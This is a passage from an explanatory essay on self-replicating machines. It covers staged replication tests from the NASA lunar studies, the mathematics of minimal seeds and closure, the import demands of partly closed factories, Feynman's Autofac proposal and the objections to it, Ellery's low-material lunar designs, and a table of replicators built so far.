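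Designers can make closure easier to achieve. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro recommended a limited set of standard parts, so that fewer machines could make them all. The growing factory also avoids some difficult machinery. Its robots have to find their way around a landscape that mining keeps changing, and doing this by sight would take good cameras, elaborate software and a lot of memory, so the team gave them radio beacons instead. With masts two meters high and about 2.6 kilometers apart, a robot could always receive at least three beacons and work out its position to within a centimeter. Simple transmitters are easier for the factory to copy than a vision system for every robot.

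### From supplied parts to raw soil

The team also wanted to test the lower rungs of its ladder of goals in hardware, in four phases.

In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies. It copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then build a third robot to show that it can reproduce and doesn't just look like a copy. The team called this step the Fertility Test.

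In Phase B, the robot receives additional kinds of parts and has to make useful products as well as more robots. This tests whether the robot is what Gershenson and Čejková call a maker-replicator, but it still makes none of the parts itself.

Phase C is much harder because the robot receives only industrial stock, such as metal bars, sheets and ingots. It needs machines to turn this stock into parts, and the system must also be able to make every component of those machines. Parts closure first becomes a practical problem here, because making those components can require further machines, which have components of their own.

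In Phase D, the system receives only ores, minerals and soil of the kinds found on the Earth or the Moon. It must make its own stock, alloys and process chemicals, so it needs materials closure as well as parts closure. A system that completed Phase D could replicate itself from natural raw materials. But the outline of the phases does not require the system to build its own power supply, so it could pass all four without energy closure.

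The team planned only the beginning in detail. Robot 1 would take circuit cards and arm sections from a parts store and build Robot 2. It would then plug in Robot 2's power cord, copy its own software onto a diskette, insert the diskette into Robot 2's computer and press the start button. Robot 2 would build Robot 3 in the same way. In a longer version, each robot would build two others, for a total of seven after two generations. The parts would be bolted together so that the robots could take one another apart and repeat the demonstration.

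Freitas and Gilbreath report an estimate that this demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. Even assembly from supplied parts was difficult at the time, because manufacturers built robot arms by hand and the arms were weak for their weight. The designers would probably have had to redesign the arm until a similar arm could assemble it. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro allowed twenty years for their whole development and demonstration program.

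## How the smallest seed is defined and found

If someone compiled the full parts inventory that the NASA team lacked and listed exactly what is needed to make each machine, finding the smallest seed would be a mathematical problem. Engineers, chemists and biologists have all worked on versions of this problem.

### Recipes and closure

A recipe lists the things that must all be present and what they make together. If making a robot takes a lathe and a winding machine, the lathe alone is not enough. Recipes omit ore and sunlight if the surroundings supply them freely.

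The closure of a starting set is the set itself plus everything it can eventually make. To find it, go through the recipes, add the product of every recipe whose requirements are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. In symbols, for a starting set S:

S₀ = S

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ plus the products of every recipe whose requirements are all in Sₖ

The closure of S is the set at which this sequence stops growing, and S is a seed if its closure is the whole system. The lunar studies used "closure" differently, to mean a property that a factory had or lacked.

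Biologists do the same calculation for microbes. Here the recipes are the chemical reactions that a microbe's genes make possible, and the seed is a set of nutrients from which the microbe can make everything else it needs. *Prediction of source nutrients for microorganisms using metabolic networks* (Bulka, Ghassemi Nedjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that biologists have labeled more than 80 percent of identifiable microbes "uncultivable", largely because nobody knows what to feed them.

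### A worked example

Take an invented system of four machines: a robot R, a lathe L, a furnace F, and a winder M that makes coils for motors. There are four recipes:

- R needs L and M.
- L needs F and R.
- F needs L and R.
- M needs L and R.

No single machine is a seed, because every recipe needs two different machines and a single one can't start any of them. That leaves six pairs to try:

| Starting pair | What happens | Seed? |
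|---|---|---|
| R and L | They make F and M | Yes |
| R and F | They make L, then R and L make M | Yes |
| L and M | They make R, then L and R make F | Yes |
| R and M | L needs F, and F needs L | No |
| L and F | R needs M, and M needs R | No |
| F and M | R needs L, and L needs R | No |

The smallest seeds are therefore R with L, R with F, and L with M. In each pair that fails, the two missing machines need each other. The result depends on the details of the recipes. L with M works only because the example lets a lathe and a winder build a robot without another robot to assemble it. If building a robot also required a robot, every seed would have to contain R.

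Now suppose that R also needs chips, K. Only a chip plant, P, can make K, and building P takes L and K. A set with neither K nor P can never make either, because whichever came first would need the other, so every seed must contain K or P. The smallest seeds now have three members, one of the three old pairs plus either K or P. That gives six smallest seeds. They are all the same size if we only count items, but a chip plant is far heavier than the chips needed to build it.

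### Generation theory and Gitik's solution

Pierre Kabamba, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, developed generation theory to study self-reproducing systems. A "machine" in this theory is anything that might reproduce, including a microbe or a few lines of computer code. A generation function specifies what each machine produces from each list of resources. In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (2011), Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy used the theory to give each machine a rank for its ability to reproduce. They proved that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring, and that a machine can avoid this decline only if its rank reaches a minimum, which they named after von Neumann.

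Kabamba and Menezes also devised methods for finding the best seed in some special cases. Their generation function describes one machine working on an ordered list of resources. *A New Solution to the Optimal Seeding Problem* (Gitik, 2018) replaces it with a function in which a set of machines works on a set of resources and may produce several machines at once. The system may take machines apart for materials after using them. But it can't count a machine as a product if that machine was among the resources, which rules out the trivial case where someone supplies the finished machine.

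Gitik's solution maps every possible combination of machines. The four-machine example has 16 combinations, including the empty one. An arrow leads from one combination to another if the first can produce the second from available resources. For the example to work, the product has to include the old machines that remain. One arrow leads from L and M to L, M and R, and another leads from there to the full set. Every combination with a path to the full set is a seed.

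Each arrow also has a cost, which may include money, energy and time. The total cost of a path is the cost of shipping the first combination plus the cost of every later production step. Suppose shipping costs 5 for R, 4 for L, 3 for M and 2 for F, and building on site costs 6 for R or L and 1 for F or M. Shipping R with F costs only 7, as does shipping L with M, but building the missing machines brings either total to 14. R with L costs 9 to ship but only 11 in total, so it is the cheapest choice. The seed that is lightest to launch may therefore cost more overall if the machines it leaves out are hard to build.

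The method always finds the best seed, provided that the numbers of machines and resources are finite, the full set can replicate itself, and the costs and product of every combination of machines with every combination of resources are already known. These conditions guarantee that the search ends, but it can still be slow because each additional machine doubles the number of combinations. Twenty machines have about a million combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Gitik calls the solution "remarkably simple", and the idea is simple, but nobody could list all the combinations for a real factory.

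A list of recipes requires much less information than Gitik's function, and a computer can quickly work out the closure of any one starting set. But there are too many starting sets to try them all, so a practical method would need a way to skip most of them.

### Why the smallest seed is hard to find

Probably no quick method can find the smallest seed for every list of recipes. Bichoupan (2022), in *Complexity Results for Implication Bases of Convex Geometries*, proves that finding a smallest set whose closure is everything is *NP-hard*, and credits Lucchesi and Osborn with an equivalent result about databases. A quick method for an NP-hard problem would give quick methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of the hardest of them.

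The proof turns a logic puzzle into something like a factory. The puzzle has yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which is met by any one of certain answers. For each choice, the factory has a "yes" machine and a "no" machine. Each machine makes a token for every condition that its answer satisfies, and a complete set of tokens makes a master key. A machine can be made only by its partner, using the master key, so every seed must contain at least one machine from each pair. A seed with only one machine from each pair and nothing else exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always find the smallest seed quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

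The same difficulty applies to finding the lightest seed, since that is the same problem whenever all the machines weigh the same.

### Self-sustaining sets in chemistry

Chemists who study the origin of life have a related problem. An autocatalytic set, an idea Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1971, is a network of reactions that makes its own catalysts. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, just as a lathe isn't used up by cutting a shaft. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) gives the exact conditions. For every reaction, all the ingredients and at least one catalyst must either belong to the food set, which is the molecules that are freely available, or be something the network can build up from it.

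A simple algorithm finds the largest such set. It starts with all the reactions, computes what they can make from the food, and deletes every reaction that lacks an ingredient or has no available catalyst. Each deletion may remove something another reaction needs, so the algorithm repeats these steps on the remaining reactions until there is nothing left to delete. The reactions that remain are the largest autocatalytic set, and if none remain, the network has no such set. This works because combining two autocatalytic sets always gives another one, so a single largest set contains all the rest. In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to the number of molecule types times the cube of the number of reactions, so a computer can handle quite large networks.

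Steel, Hordijk and Smith proved in *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) that finding a smallest autocatalytic set is NP-hard. It is easy to delete reactions until removing any more would make the whole set collapse, but a network may contain many such irreducible sets of different sizes. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) shows that their number can grow exponentially. In *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (2013), Hordijk, Wills and Steel randomly generated 100 irreducible sets within one network of 2,044 reactions, and their sizes ranged from 33 to 57 reactions.

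A designer who trims a set of machines one at a time faces the same problem. Suppose the four-machine example also included Bradley's all-purpose machine, that this machine could build R and L by itself, and that R and L could build it. It would then be a seed on its own. But if the designer discarded it first, the trimming would end with a pair, and removing either of those machines would not reveal the one-machine seed.

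A smallest autocatalytic set is the shortest list of reactions that can keep itself going, so it corresponds more closely to the smallest closed industry than to the smallest seed. The nearest chemical equivalent of a seed is whatever gets those reactions started. In Hordijk's example, two molecules each catalyze the formation of the other, like K and P. One of the two reactions must first happen without its catalyst, and eventually it will, because a catalyst only makes a reaction faster. A chip plant does not form spontaneously, so somebody has to deliver K or P. Hordijk and colleagues asked how many reactions in a given set must run without a catalyst before the rest can follow, and showed that this problem is NP-hard too.

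Chemists have also asked how large autocatalytic sets are when they first become possible. Steel and colleagues simulated a chemistry of short strings of zeros and ones, in which chance decided which molecule catalyzed which of 16,388 reactions. They slowly raised the average number of reactions that each molecule catalyzed. Autocatalytic sets first appeared when this average was about 1.2, in six of 1,000 trials, and were already large, with an average of 1,222 reactions, or 624 after trimming. The paper also contains a proof that small sets become vanishingly unlikely at this threshold as the maximum string length grows. This is weak evidence about industry, because engineers choose which machines make which instead of leaving it to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a closed system can start small and add the rest later.

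### When the problem is easy

These results concern the worst case, and some kinds of network are much easier. *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (2018) describes one in which the food set already contains the ingredients of every reaction. A smallest autocatalytic set is then quick to find, because each reaction needs only a catalyst from outside the food set, and the network reduces to a diagram of arrows from each catalyst to what it helps to make.

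Some biologists simplify metabolism in a similar way even when reactions need several inputs at once. *Graph-Based Analysis of the Metabolic Exchanges between Two Co-Resident Intracellular Symbionts*, a study of two bacteria that live inside an insect, draws an arrow from one compound to another if some reaction produces the second from the first. Compounds that can all reach one another along the arrows form a group, and the method takes one compound from each group that no outside arrow enters. One is enough because, according to the description of *RevEcoR*, a software package for this kind of analysis, a cell that can make one member of a group can make all the others.

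This method fails for the worked example. Arrows run from L to R and back, from L to F and back, and from L to M and on to R. All four machines therefore form one group, and by this method any one of them would be a seed, but none is. Adding K and P doesn't help, because the arrows from L to P, from P to K and from K to R put all six machines in one group. The method still gives a seed size of one, but the correct size is three. Estimating seed size by following each supply chain separately could lead to the same mistake, because it would miss that some machines have to be present together.

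### What the recipes leave out

A closure calculation ignores quantities. Once K is in the set, it stays there, however many chips the system uses. Suppose a seed contains L, M and only one chip. If the chip goes into the plant, the plant can make more chips, and the system can then make everything else. If it goes into a robot, the plant has no chip, and the system can't continue unless it takes the robot apart.

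Biologists account for quantities with flux balance analysis, a method for finding reaction rates that make the cell grow as fast as possible without any compound piling up inside it. But a network can balance and still be impossible to start. Steel and colleagues describe three reactions in a ring, each of which needs some food and the product of another. Once the ring is running, it replaces everything it uses, but none of the reactions can start with food alone. A seed therefore has to let the network both start and stay in balance. Bulka and colleagues describe software that checks both conditions together, though this makes the search slower.

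The calculation also ignores wear. If the seed is R with F, the robot must last until it has built a lathe, but the recipes are written as if it lasts forever. They also ignore time, so a recipe that takes a century counts the same as one that takes an hour. Gitik's costs can include time, but they don't account for wear.

Recipes also leave out errors. Kabamba and colleagues simulated a robot arm with two joints that builds another arm by picking up components and putting them in place. The new arm counted as a successful copy if every component was within a set tolerance. Small errors grew from one generation to the next until the arms could no longer reproduce. When the arms could sense and correct their errors, reproduction continued. The recipe "an arm and a supply of parts make an arm" is the same in both cases.

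All these omissions make the calculated seed too small. A reliable seed would also need spare parts, extra chips, measuring instruments and duplicate machines.

### How a new recipe shrinks the seed

A recipe missing from the list has the opposite effect. Suppose that, in the four-machine example, the robot can also make a lathe without the furnace by slowly filing the parts, so L needs only R. The robot can then make a lathe and use it to make the furnace and the winder, which makes R a seed by itself. The smallest seed shrinks from two machines to one, although the system has the same four machines.

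With chips included, the new recipe reduces the smallest seed from three items to two, either R and K or R and P. Another recipe that let R and L make a crude chip without the plant would reduce the seed to R alone. Neither recipe has to be efficient, because the system needs each one only once and can use the better method afterwards.

Adding a new recipe can never make the smallest seed larger, because all the old ones remain available. The smallest seed for a list of known recipes may therefore shrink as more recipes are discovered. Biologists often face this problem because their lists of reactions are incomplete. *Hybrid Metabolic Network Completion* (2018) gives a small example in which three nutrients are not enough to set off a target reaction, because the known reactions produce neither of the two compounds it needs. With two more reactions on the list, the same three nutrients are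 enough to produce both compounds.

The seed includes instructions as well as machines and materials, so a better recipe adds to it. The robot that makes a lathe by filing the parts by hand has to carry instructions for doing so, and somebody has to work them out first. If the robot must discover the method after it arrives, it needs enough material and working life to allow for failed attempts.

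## Incomplete closure: imported parts, minimum scale and the variety of modern industry

A factory that makes 96 percent of its own mass must still import the other four percent, and the amount it imports grows as the factory does.

### What a few percent adds up to

Suppose a seed of mass M doubles n times, and c is its closure ratio by mass. The industry builds (2ⁿ − 1)M of new equipment, and somebody has to supply the share it can't make:

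imports = (2ⁿ − 1)(1 − c)M

Ten doublings of a 100-ton seed add 102,300 tons. At 96 percent closure, this requires about 4,092 tons of imports, or 41 times the weight of the seed. At 99.9 percent, it requires about 102 tons, roughly the weight of the seed. Half of the imports are needed in the last doubling in either case. The formula ignores imported parts that wear out, so the real totals would be higher.

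Each further doubling roughly doubles the total weight of imports. To keep that total down to the weight of the seed through 20 doublings, closure would have to reach about 99.9999 percent.

A limit on deliveries eventually ends exponential growth. Suppose rockets can bring 100 tons of parts a year to a factory that starts at 100 tons, has 96 percent closure and doubles every year. In the sixth year it would need 128 tons of imports. From then on it can add only 2,500 tons a year, however large it gets, because each imported ton goes into 25 tons of equipment.

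One way around this is to send all the vitamins at the start. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a spacecraft carrying enough vitamins for 3,000 replicators, called spiders, each made of 95 to 99 percent asteroid material. The vitamins would therefore weigh 30 to 150 times as much as one spider, and if the population started from a single spider, they would run out during the twelfth doubling. The probe in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) would print its own mechanical parts from metal clay and carry spare electronics for its copies. Its advertised weight of under 100 kilograms excludes those spares.

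### Why weight is a poor measure for chips

Suppose a 100-kilogram robot contains 100 grams of chips. A factory that makes everything except the chips has 99.9 percent closure by mass, but without deliveries it can't make a single working robot. If it receives half the chips it needs, it is short of only 0.05 percent of the mass, yet it completes only half the robots. The scarcest part sets the number of copies:

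copies = the smallest value, over all parts, of (number supplied ÷ number needed per copy)

Closure by mass is useful for working out launch costs. For an industry on Earth that has to pay for its imports, closure by value is more relevant, and it will usually be much lower because chips cost far more per kilogram than steel. Neither ratio measures how much equipment it would take to end the imports. Making the last 0.1 percent of the mass could easily require more machinery than making the rest. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* recommends stopping short of full closure because the industry would have to devote much of its resources to chip-making machinery every time it copied itself.

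### The Autofac

On Earth, a replicator could buy its vitamins, the parts it can't make itself. The engineer Carl Feynman (2024) designed such a replicator on paper in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His Autofac is a metal shed about one meter on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimeters tall runs a machine shop at one-fifth of normal scale. The shop has a computer-controlled lathe and mill, a tool grinder, a hardening oven, a press, hand tools, and equipment for rolling sheet, drawing wire, winding motors, and making screws and ball bearings.

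To copy itself, the Autofac takes in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It builds a second shed against the first to keep the rain out, then spends about a month making and installing the contents. This leaves two Autofacs and a can of scrap and used oil. Between copies, it could make custom metal parts for sale.

An AI model in a distant data center runs the robot. Ordinary software does the arithmetic, keeps track of thousands of tasks, and turns drawings into tool movements. The AI picks the next task, clamps the work in place, and detects when something goes wrong. If it can't resolve a problem, it sends the question to a person, and the answer goes to every other Autofac too.

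Feynman worked out the copying time from the price of a full-size machine shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, which came to about a year of a machinist's work. A professional machinist agreed with this figure, which Feynman considers weak evidence. He then adjusted it. At the same speed of motion, a machine one-fifth the size finishes each movement in one-fifth of the time. The robot never sleeps, which makes it four times as fast, but it is clumsier than a person, so he doubled the result:

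1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

The Autofac is small so that it can copy itself quickly. By Feynman's figures, a full-size robotic shop would weigh 6,250 kilograms and take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years, one such shop would have grown to 100 tons, while one Autofac would have grown to 50,000 tons.

The inputs are 92 percent steel by weight, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including copper wire, furnace clay, abrasives, insulation and all the electronics. Feynman had no parts list, and estimated these shares by scaling down what the American economy uses.

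At this stage, the Autofac has no materials closure, since it imports 60 kilograms to make a 50-kilogram copy. Feynman's plan for changing that is set on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where, after a year, about a thousand Autofacs would begin building windmills and a steel mill. Each new Autofac would then need only a "starter pack" of about one kilogram, and two years later there would be a billion Autofacs.

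One kilogram is about right for the 2 percent, but the lubricant would add 3.6 kilograms per copy. Feynman suggests that the Autofacs might eventually make the lubricant from carbon in the air. Even without it, a billion starter packs would weigh a million tons, and half of them would have to arrive in the last five weeks.

### Objections to the Autofac

The proposal drew detailed criticism from readers, some of them engineers. One objected that modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which wear out and cost a lot. Feynman replied that the Autofac would make its own steel tools, as Bradley's shop would, and could soften worn ones to recut them. But he had high-speed steel in mind, which contains uncommon metals, and the simpler steels that hobbyists use wear out much faster. The Autofac would therefore have to either import another material or spend more time sharpening its tools.

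Alloys caused a longer argument. Industry uses a huge number of them, and one reader thought that substituting one for another could make a part three, four or ten times as expensive. Feynman expected to manage with about six alloys and four sizes of machine screw, and pointed out that machinists often make good parts from unidentified scrap. He was rightly a little reluctant to use this as evidence, because a part that works in a workshop video may not last in a bearing or a furnace.

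The same reader asked about motor cores, which are stacks of thin steel plates. Factories stamp these plates in bulk, while milling them one at a time would be very slow and wear out many tools. Feynman agreed that milling them would be madness and pointed to his sheet-rolling machine, but rolling only makes the sheet, and something still has to cut out the plates. The problem also casts doubt on the five-week estimate, because the price of a motor reflects the labor used in a specialized factory, and a general-purpose shop might need far more.

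Another reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit 1/32 of an inch wide, accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch, as good as the one it started with. If not, errors would build up over the generations, as they did in Kabamba's simulated robot arms. Feynman answered that toolmakers had solved this problem between 1750 and 1840, when they developed ways to make accurate tools with less accurate ones. These methods depend on lapping, in which a worker rubs surfaces with abrasive powder until they are true. Feynman had left abrasive powder off his list of imports, and added it after this exchange. Since nobody has built the design, it probably has other small omissions like this one.

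Cost is the most serious objection. Manufacturers use carbide and molded plastic because they are cheaper, so a shop without them should lose to ordinary industry. Feynman replied that an Autofac can be inefficient as long as its products are worth more than its inputs, because fast copying makes up for the inefficiency. That works only if the steel parts remain valuable when a billion Autofacs are making them. One critic expected them to be worth much less than their weight suggests, since shaping steel is the easy part and most of the effort goes into the starter packs. Another saw little point in an Autofac in a manufacturing center such as Shenzhen, where suppliers of every part are nearby. It would make more sense where shipping is expensive and people are hard to support.

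Feynman calls the machine feasible in his post, but he wrote in the discussion that the whole plan probably wouldn't work unless the AI running it had general intelligence near human level or better.

### Why the last percent is so hard

The Autofac can't make its own steel partly because small furnaces waste heat. Molten steel stores heat in proportion to its volume and loses it through its surface. A block one-tenth as wide has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface, so it cools ten times as fast. Feynman guessed, without doing the calculation, that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic meter, or nearly eight tons of steel, which he counts as enough for 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, weighing 750 tons in total, if each reloads once a month. Small foundries melt steel by the kilogram, so a smaller system could work, but it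 would use more energy.

A chip plant is much harder to shrink. A modern one costs on the order of ten billion dollars and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes, each with its own supplies, according to *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016). Older chips are easier to make, but a participant in the Autofac discussion pointed out that even 1980s-quality chips require a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure chemicals. The Autofacs would have to build a chemical industry before making their first chip. They would also need chemical plants for lubricants, plastic insulation, furnace linings and protective coatings.

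Every new material adds a plant, and every plant has a minimum size. If there are m materials that each need their own plant, and the smallest workable plant for material i weighs sᵢ, then

mass of the closed system ≥ s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ

If a closed system needs 50 materials and each requires a plant of at least 20 tons, the system weighs at least 1,000 tons, even if it uses only a few grams of most of those materials. Once a plant is as small as possible, using less of its material doesn't shrink it, and the system can eliminate the plant only by doing without the material. The last percent of a machine's mass may contain most of its different materials, and would then account for most of the plants.

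The plants can also slow growth. If a 100-ton machine shop can build its own weight in a year, copying itself and 1,000 tons of plants would take eleven years. But the industry can put off copying the plants and add more shops around them until the plants are working at full capacity. A large minimum size makes closure hard to reach, but it matters less as the industry grows.

### Ellery's answer: fewer materials

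Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has spent years redesigning machines to use fewer materials. He starts with the electric motor, because lathes, mills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are mostly motors in different arrangements. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020), he says that motors printed from basic materials are the key to a self-replicating machine for the Moon.

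The 2016 design relies mainly on iron and its alloys. It uses wrought iron and cast iron for structure, tungsten steel for cutting tools, and silicon steel for motor cores. The motors use coils in place of permanent magnets, which would require rare elements such as neodymium. Glass and ceramics provide insulation. The design uses silicone plastic only where flexibility is needed, because carbon is scarce on the Moon.

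Ellery replaces computer chips with vacuum tubes, the glass switches and amplifiers used in early computers. The tubes require only simple parts, and the same technology can generate electricity from concentrated sunlight and supply the electron beam for a metal printer. Small circuits that imitate nerve cells would control the robots. Ellery's team built one with two artificial neurons that steered a desktop robot around obstacles.

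These substitutions make the machines perform worse. Solar cells made from simple lunar silicon would convert only 1 to 5 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with the 15 percent the NASA designers assumed, so they would need three to fifteen times the area. The vacuum-tube generator might reach 10 percent. Ellery's first printed motor had too much friction between its rough plastic parts. A metal version worked, but its heat-driven wires limited it to about one turn per second. His team then printed the steel core of a conventional motor, but the struts holding its layers together let stray currents circulate and waste energy. When he published the design, the team had not yet printed a complete motor or any of the circuits.

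Robots would also see less well. *Bio-Inspired Strategies Are Adaptable to Sensors Manufactured on the Moon* (Ellery, 2024) describes cameras built from light-sensitive tubes, which are so large that a camera can have only a few pixels. The paper proposes making up for some of this by copying animals. With modest circuits, a robot could navigate as insects do, by how fast the scene moves past it. It could also point a small patch of sharper vision at whatever it needs to examine.

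The greatest loss is in computing. Colossus, the British wartime computer that Ellery gives as an example, had 2,400 tubes. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If a tube weighed ten grams and replaced one transistor, replacing a single H100 would take 800,000 tons of tubes. Vacuum tubes may be enough to control motors and simple robots, but they can't run anything like the AI that Feynman's Autofac requires. A system that used them would need to import chips for its AI or rely on very simple control.

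Even this design doesn't reach full closure. Nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium would have to come from asteroid remains buried in the Moon. Sodium and chlorine, which the chemical plants recycle, would come from Earth as salt. Ellery considers this an advantage, because people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding it. The list of materials has also grown. In 2016 he avoided extracting aluminum, but by 2024 his sensors used aluminum wiring. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still puts "simplicity over sophistication", but proposes nuclear power, which adds reactor fuel to the materials the industry must find and process.

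### Human work as an import

A factory that needs human labour imports it, much as it imports chips. Binder argues that this need not hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. If people must do a share h of the work, production can grow by a factor of 1/h before this happens. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, and Binder expects that somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

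The calculation assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. If only one in ten of them could learn it, the workers available for it would rise from 5 percent of the workforce to 14.5 percent, and production could less than triple. The calculation also assumes that the economy starts with a full workforce. A factory on the Moon has no spare workers to move, so a single task it can't do could stop production entirely, just as a missing chip could.

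Feynman faced the same problem with requests for help. If each Autofac needed one hour of human help a week, a thousand would occupy 25 people full time, and a billion would occupy 25 million. To keep the total steady, the help per machine would have to halve each time the number of machines doubled, which is every five weeks. Feynman thought this might happen because each solution would go to all the machines, but he called it "a hope and only a hope".

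One engineer in the Autofac discussion described a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate metal cutting completely and had not succeeded. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to replace worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, spend up to an hour getting the dimensions right again, and clear away tangled metal shavings. Even so, the partly automated machines outproduced manual ones, and the company made good money.

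### Can part of the economy split off?

In January 2026, a manufacturing engineer and his critics argued online about whether a nearly closed part of the economy could grow on its own. He was responding to a common calculation that automating a share X of the economy can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X). If 95 percent is automated, output can rise at most 20-fold. This is Binder's limit applied to the whole economy, on the assumption that all sectors must grow together.

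The engineer denied that the rest of the economy must grow in proportion to manufacturing. Ten times as many factories don't require ten times as many lawsuits or doctor's visits. He imagined an automated core of mining and manufacturing that makes its own machines and buys only a few things from outside, such as chips and rare metals. Such a core could grow as long as it could get those imports, even if the rest of the economy didn't grow.

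His main critic replied that the economy is too tightly connected for this. Almost every product depends on steel, concrete, copper wire and other staples, directly or within two or three steps. A self-contained economy in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all of these at close to world prices. It would therefore need to be at least as broad as a large country's economy, and so would contain most sectors.

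The engineer conceded that the core would be very large and hard to separate, and that the 1/(1 − X) limit would hold at first. But he thought the core would be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which makes consumer goods. A reader of Feynman's proposal had similarly argued that a world without pianos, piano factories and piano teachers could still reproduce its industry. The engineer also thought designers could avoid many tasks that robots find difficult, such as handling floppy wires and sheets of foam. A product could use rigid metal conductors instead of wires, and a machine could produce the foam inside the part that needs it.

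The critic's point about connections is weaker than it seems, because if everything depends on the same few dozen staples, those staples might form a fairly compact core. That depends on whether making them requires only one another or also thousands of other products, and neither side had the full list of recipes needed to settle this. The demand for competitive prices also applies only to a core that has to sell to the outside world. One that doesn't could be far less efficient and still grow.

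But the engineer's argument also had a large gap, because it depended on AI that could design and repair industrial machinery, and he acknowledged that the language models of the time couldn't design anything mechanical. The core is also not really independent while it still buys chips, since it can grow only as fast as chip deliveries do.

### How countries acquire new industries

Research on trade offers some evidence about how industries depend on one another. In 2007, César Hidalgo, Ricardo Hausmann and colleagues published a map of exports called the product space, in which two products are close together if countries that export one tend to export the other. Suppose ten countries are strong exporters of pumps, eight of valves, and six of both. Then 60 percent of the pump exporters also export valves, and 75 percent of the valve exporters also export pumps. The closeness of the two products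 is the lower figure, 0.6.

Hidalgo and colleagues found that countries usually move into products closely related to the ones they already export. Machinery, metal products and chemicals are closely related to many other products, while many raw materials and farm products are closely related to few. A country that exports mainly ore or fruit therefore finds it hard to move into machinery, metal products or chemicals.

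This supports the critic to some extent. Industries seem to need bundles of skills, suppliers and institutions, and countries rarely acquire a distant industry by itself. A new site starting with only a mine and a few machine tools might face the same difficulty. But the map also partly supports the engineer, because the industries he wanted to automate are mostly in the dense center. A system that already had several of them would be well placed to add the others.

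The evidence is indirect because the map records exports, and a country may be able to make many things that it finds cheaper to buy. The map also reflects the limits of human workers, who take years to train and carry much of their know-how in their heads. It doesn't show how small a closed economy could be. Switzerland exports advanced machinery with a population of about nine million, but it imports many of the materials and parts, so we can infer little from its size about how large it would have to be to make everything itself.

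## Machines built so far and what they had to be given

Since 1957, people have been building machines that copy themselves. All of these machines have depended on imports, which range from complete robot modules to reels of plastic.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues divided copying into two abilities in *RepRap*, their account of a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts. *Self-assembly* is putting a copy together from parts, and *self-manufacturing* is making parts from raw materials. A machine that did both without help would be *autotrophic*, the biologists' word for organisms, such as most plants, that live on inorganic material. In 2009, they knew of no such machine.

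The table ranks the main replicators by how much work had already gone into what they were given, from the most processed inputs to the least:

| Replicator | What it was given | What it copied | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog-cell clusters (2021) | Living cells | Up to four generations | Supplied new cells for each generation |
| Model trains (1958) | Complete engines | One pair after another, until the sidings or engines ran out | Built the track and placed the first pair |
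| Stacked cubes (2005) | Motorized cubes, already programmed | A four-cube robot | Kept the robot stocked with cubes |
| Magnetic modules (2026) | Motorized modules with batteries | Two designs, once each | Steered the parent |
| LEGO robot (2003) | Four subsystems | Robots that could copy themselves in turn | Put the subsystems in position |
| Penrose's blocks (1957) | Shaped blocks | As many pairs as the loose blocks allowed | Placed the first pair and shook the track |
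| RepRap (2008) | Plastic filament, motors, electronics and hardware | The plastic parts of a second printer | Bought everything else and assembled it |

### Living cells and motorized modules

Living cells are the most sophisticated parts anyone has supplied to a replicator. In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that Xenobots, clusters of frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs, could make more clusters like themselves. When the researchers added loose frog cells to the dish, the Xenobots pushed some of them into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters. Earlier that year, Gershenson and Čejková had described Xenobots as unable to replicate.

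The researchers called this kinematic self-replication because the clusters copied themselves by moving loose material, not by growing and dividing. Round clusters soon stopped reproducing, but C-shaped ones, which a computer search had suggested, lasted up to four generations. The clusters only had to gather the cells, which already contained everything needed to stick together, develop and swim.

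Homer Jacobson, a professor at Brooklyn College, built his replicator from a model railway. Two kinds of engine, called heads and tails, ran around a loop of track in random order. Replication began only after he placed a head and a tail together on a siding. When another head came by, the first head signaled its tail to switch the track, sending the new head onto the next siding. The pair then diverted a tail there in the same way. The first pair turned itself off and the second took over, so the number of pairs grew by one at a time instead of doubling.

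According to Freitas and Merkle, the track contained much of the equipment needed for copying, including the stops at the ends of the sidings and the switches that cut off the motors. Every head also carried the instructions from the start. Jacobson designed a version that would punch a copy of its plan into a blank card, as von Neumann's theory requires, but apparently never built it. *From Idea to Reality* quotes his remark that the models are "simple assemblies of complex parts", while living things are complex assemblies of simple parts. Most of the robots that followed were also simple assemblies of complex parts.

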